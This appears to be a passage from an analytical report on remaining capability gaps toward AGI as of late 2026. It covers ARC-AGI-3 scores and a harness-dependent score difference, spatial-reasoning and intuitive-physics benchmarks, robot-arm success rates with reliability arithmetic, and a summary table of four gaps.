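ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, abstract environments that resemble video games without instructions. A player has to discover by experiment what each action does and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve every environment. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a score of 0.5 per cent for the best model in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. The ratio of the human score to the best model's score fell from 200 to 1.6 in about six months.

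These figures come from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, with this harness, Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and took 51.7 per cent fewer actions on average. It also notes that rival developers cannot use this software.

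The model was the same, so the 37-point difference came from the harness. Astra could evidently work out the rules of nearly every environment, but with the standard harness it probably lost track of some of what it had learned. The lower figure is therefore better for comparing companies. The higher figure is also relevant to whether a missing component exists, because a developer can build the same harness into a product. The result also connects this gap to continual learning, since good context management can replace lasting memory for the length of a game.

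The foundation does not call the result AGI. Its environments are closed and deterministic, and the player gets clear evidence of what has changed. A new employee learning how an office works gets delayed, ambiguous feedback, and the rules may change. The database task in *Continual Learning Bench* is closer to this, and older models learned less from it than they could have. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may later date the creation of AGI to about the time of Astra, but a nearly perfect score on the foundation's test is weak evidence for that.

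The rise from 0.5 per cent was probably more than test practice, because the foundation does not publish the environments it uses for verified scores. Developers can still build similar games and train on them, which would teach a model to explore small puzzle worlds but not to handle other kinds of novelty. Astra scored 9.6 per cent on GDPx, so mastering a puzzle test guarantees little about other work, although GDPx tasks need professional knowledge and long effort as well as quick learning. The component has largely arrived for small worlds with clear feedback. A fair test of the wider ability would use unfamiliar work that developers had no reason to prepare for.

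### Seeing and acting in the physical world

Models improved steadily on tests of vision up to 2025. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 43.8 per cent on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, and GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent in August 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can remember the layout of a space, scores rose from 38.8 to 59.7 per cent, still below the human average. If the trend on SPACE had continued in a straight line, a model would have matched people by about June 2026.

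The record on intuitive physics is less reassuring. In February 2025, researchers at Meta, including LeCun, reported that a system called V-JEPA could tell physically possible videos from impossible ones 98 per cent of the time on a test called IntPhys. V-JEPA is a world model, meant to learn how things behave from video by the kind of prediction that LeCun recommends. Four months later Meta published IntPhys 2, which has more varied and realistic scenes. The best models did only slightly better than chance on it, while people were nearly perfect. V-JEPA's high score on the first test therefore did not show a general grasp of physics.

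Robots are a harder test because they have to act on what they see. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (June 2025) was trained on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It plans by predicting the results of several possible movements and picking the one that brings it closest to the goal. In laboratories it had not seen in training, it used robot arms to pick up and place unfamiliar objects, succeeding 65 to 80 per cent of the time.

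That is far from useful, even for a simple job. A robot that clears 20 objects from a table, with an 80 per cent chance of handling each one correctly, finishes without a mistake about once in 90 attempts (0.8²⁰). To succeed half the time, it needs about 97 per cent per object, which means cutting failures from 20 per cent to about 3. If it can try once more after each failure, its chance with each object rises to 96 per cent, and it clears the table 44 per cent of the time without any improvement to its hand or vision. Retrying only works if a failed attempt breaks nothing, so the robot needs a much higher first-attempt success rate for wine glasses than for cushions.

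World models such as V-JEPA compete with language models adapted to control robots, usually by training on recordings of people operating the robots. The two approaches are partly independent, because world models learn to predict what will happen, while the adapted language models learn to copy what an operator did. But both rely mainly on cameras, so if Brooks is right about touch, both will stall at the same kind of task, such as buttoning a shirt.

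These physics and robotics results date from 2025. AI scores in other fields have changed a great deal since then, so the results are a poor guide to the size of the gap in December 2026. They do show that predicting when this component will arrive takes better evidence than one high score, and that a robot needs a higher success rate on each movement than a demonstration usually requires.

### The four gaps in December 2026

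| Gap | Measure | Threshold | Trend | Routes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Experience delivers 25% of the possible gain (June 2026) | None agreed | None yet, only single readings | Four in name, about two in substance, all dependent on judging which lessons are true | Laboratories have parts of it. No basis for a date, but a jump is possible |
| Reliable work on long tasks | 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The 80% horizon was about a tenth as long for one model | Depends on the job, for example a month's work at 80% success | Doubling about every four months on checkable tasks, apparently slower in real use | Mostly reinforcement learning on results that a program can check | Arriving for checkable work, uncertain where judgment matters |
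| Learning unfamiliar tasks | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness: 62.7% | Human efficiency, 100% | From 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months | Better models and better management of the context | Largely here for small, closed worlds, unproven for open-ended work |
| Seeing and acting in the physical world | Intuitive physics near chance, and 65–80% success at placing unfamiliar objects (both 2025) | Near-perfect physics, and about 97% per object to clear a table of 20 half the time without retries | Good for spatial reasoning up to 2025, unclear for physics and handling | World models and copying human operators, both with little sense of touch | Not near on the 2025 evidence, which may be out of date |
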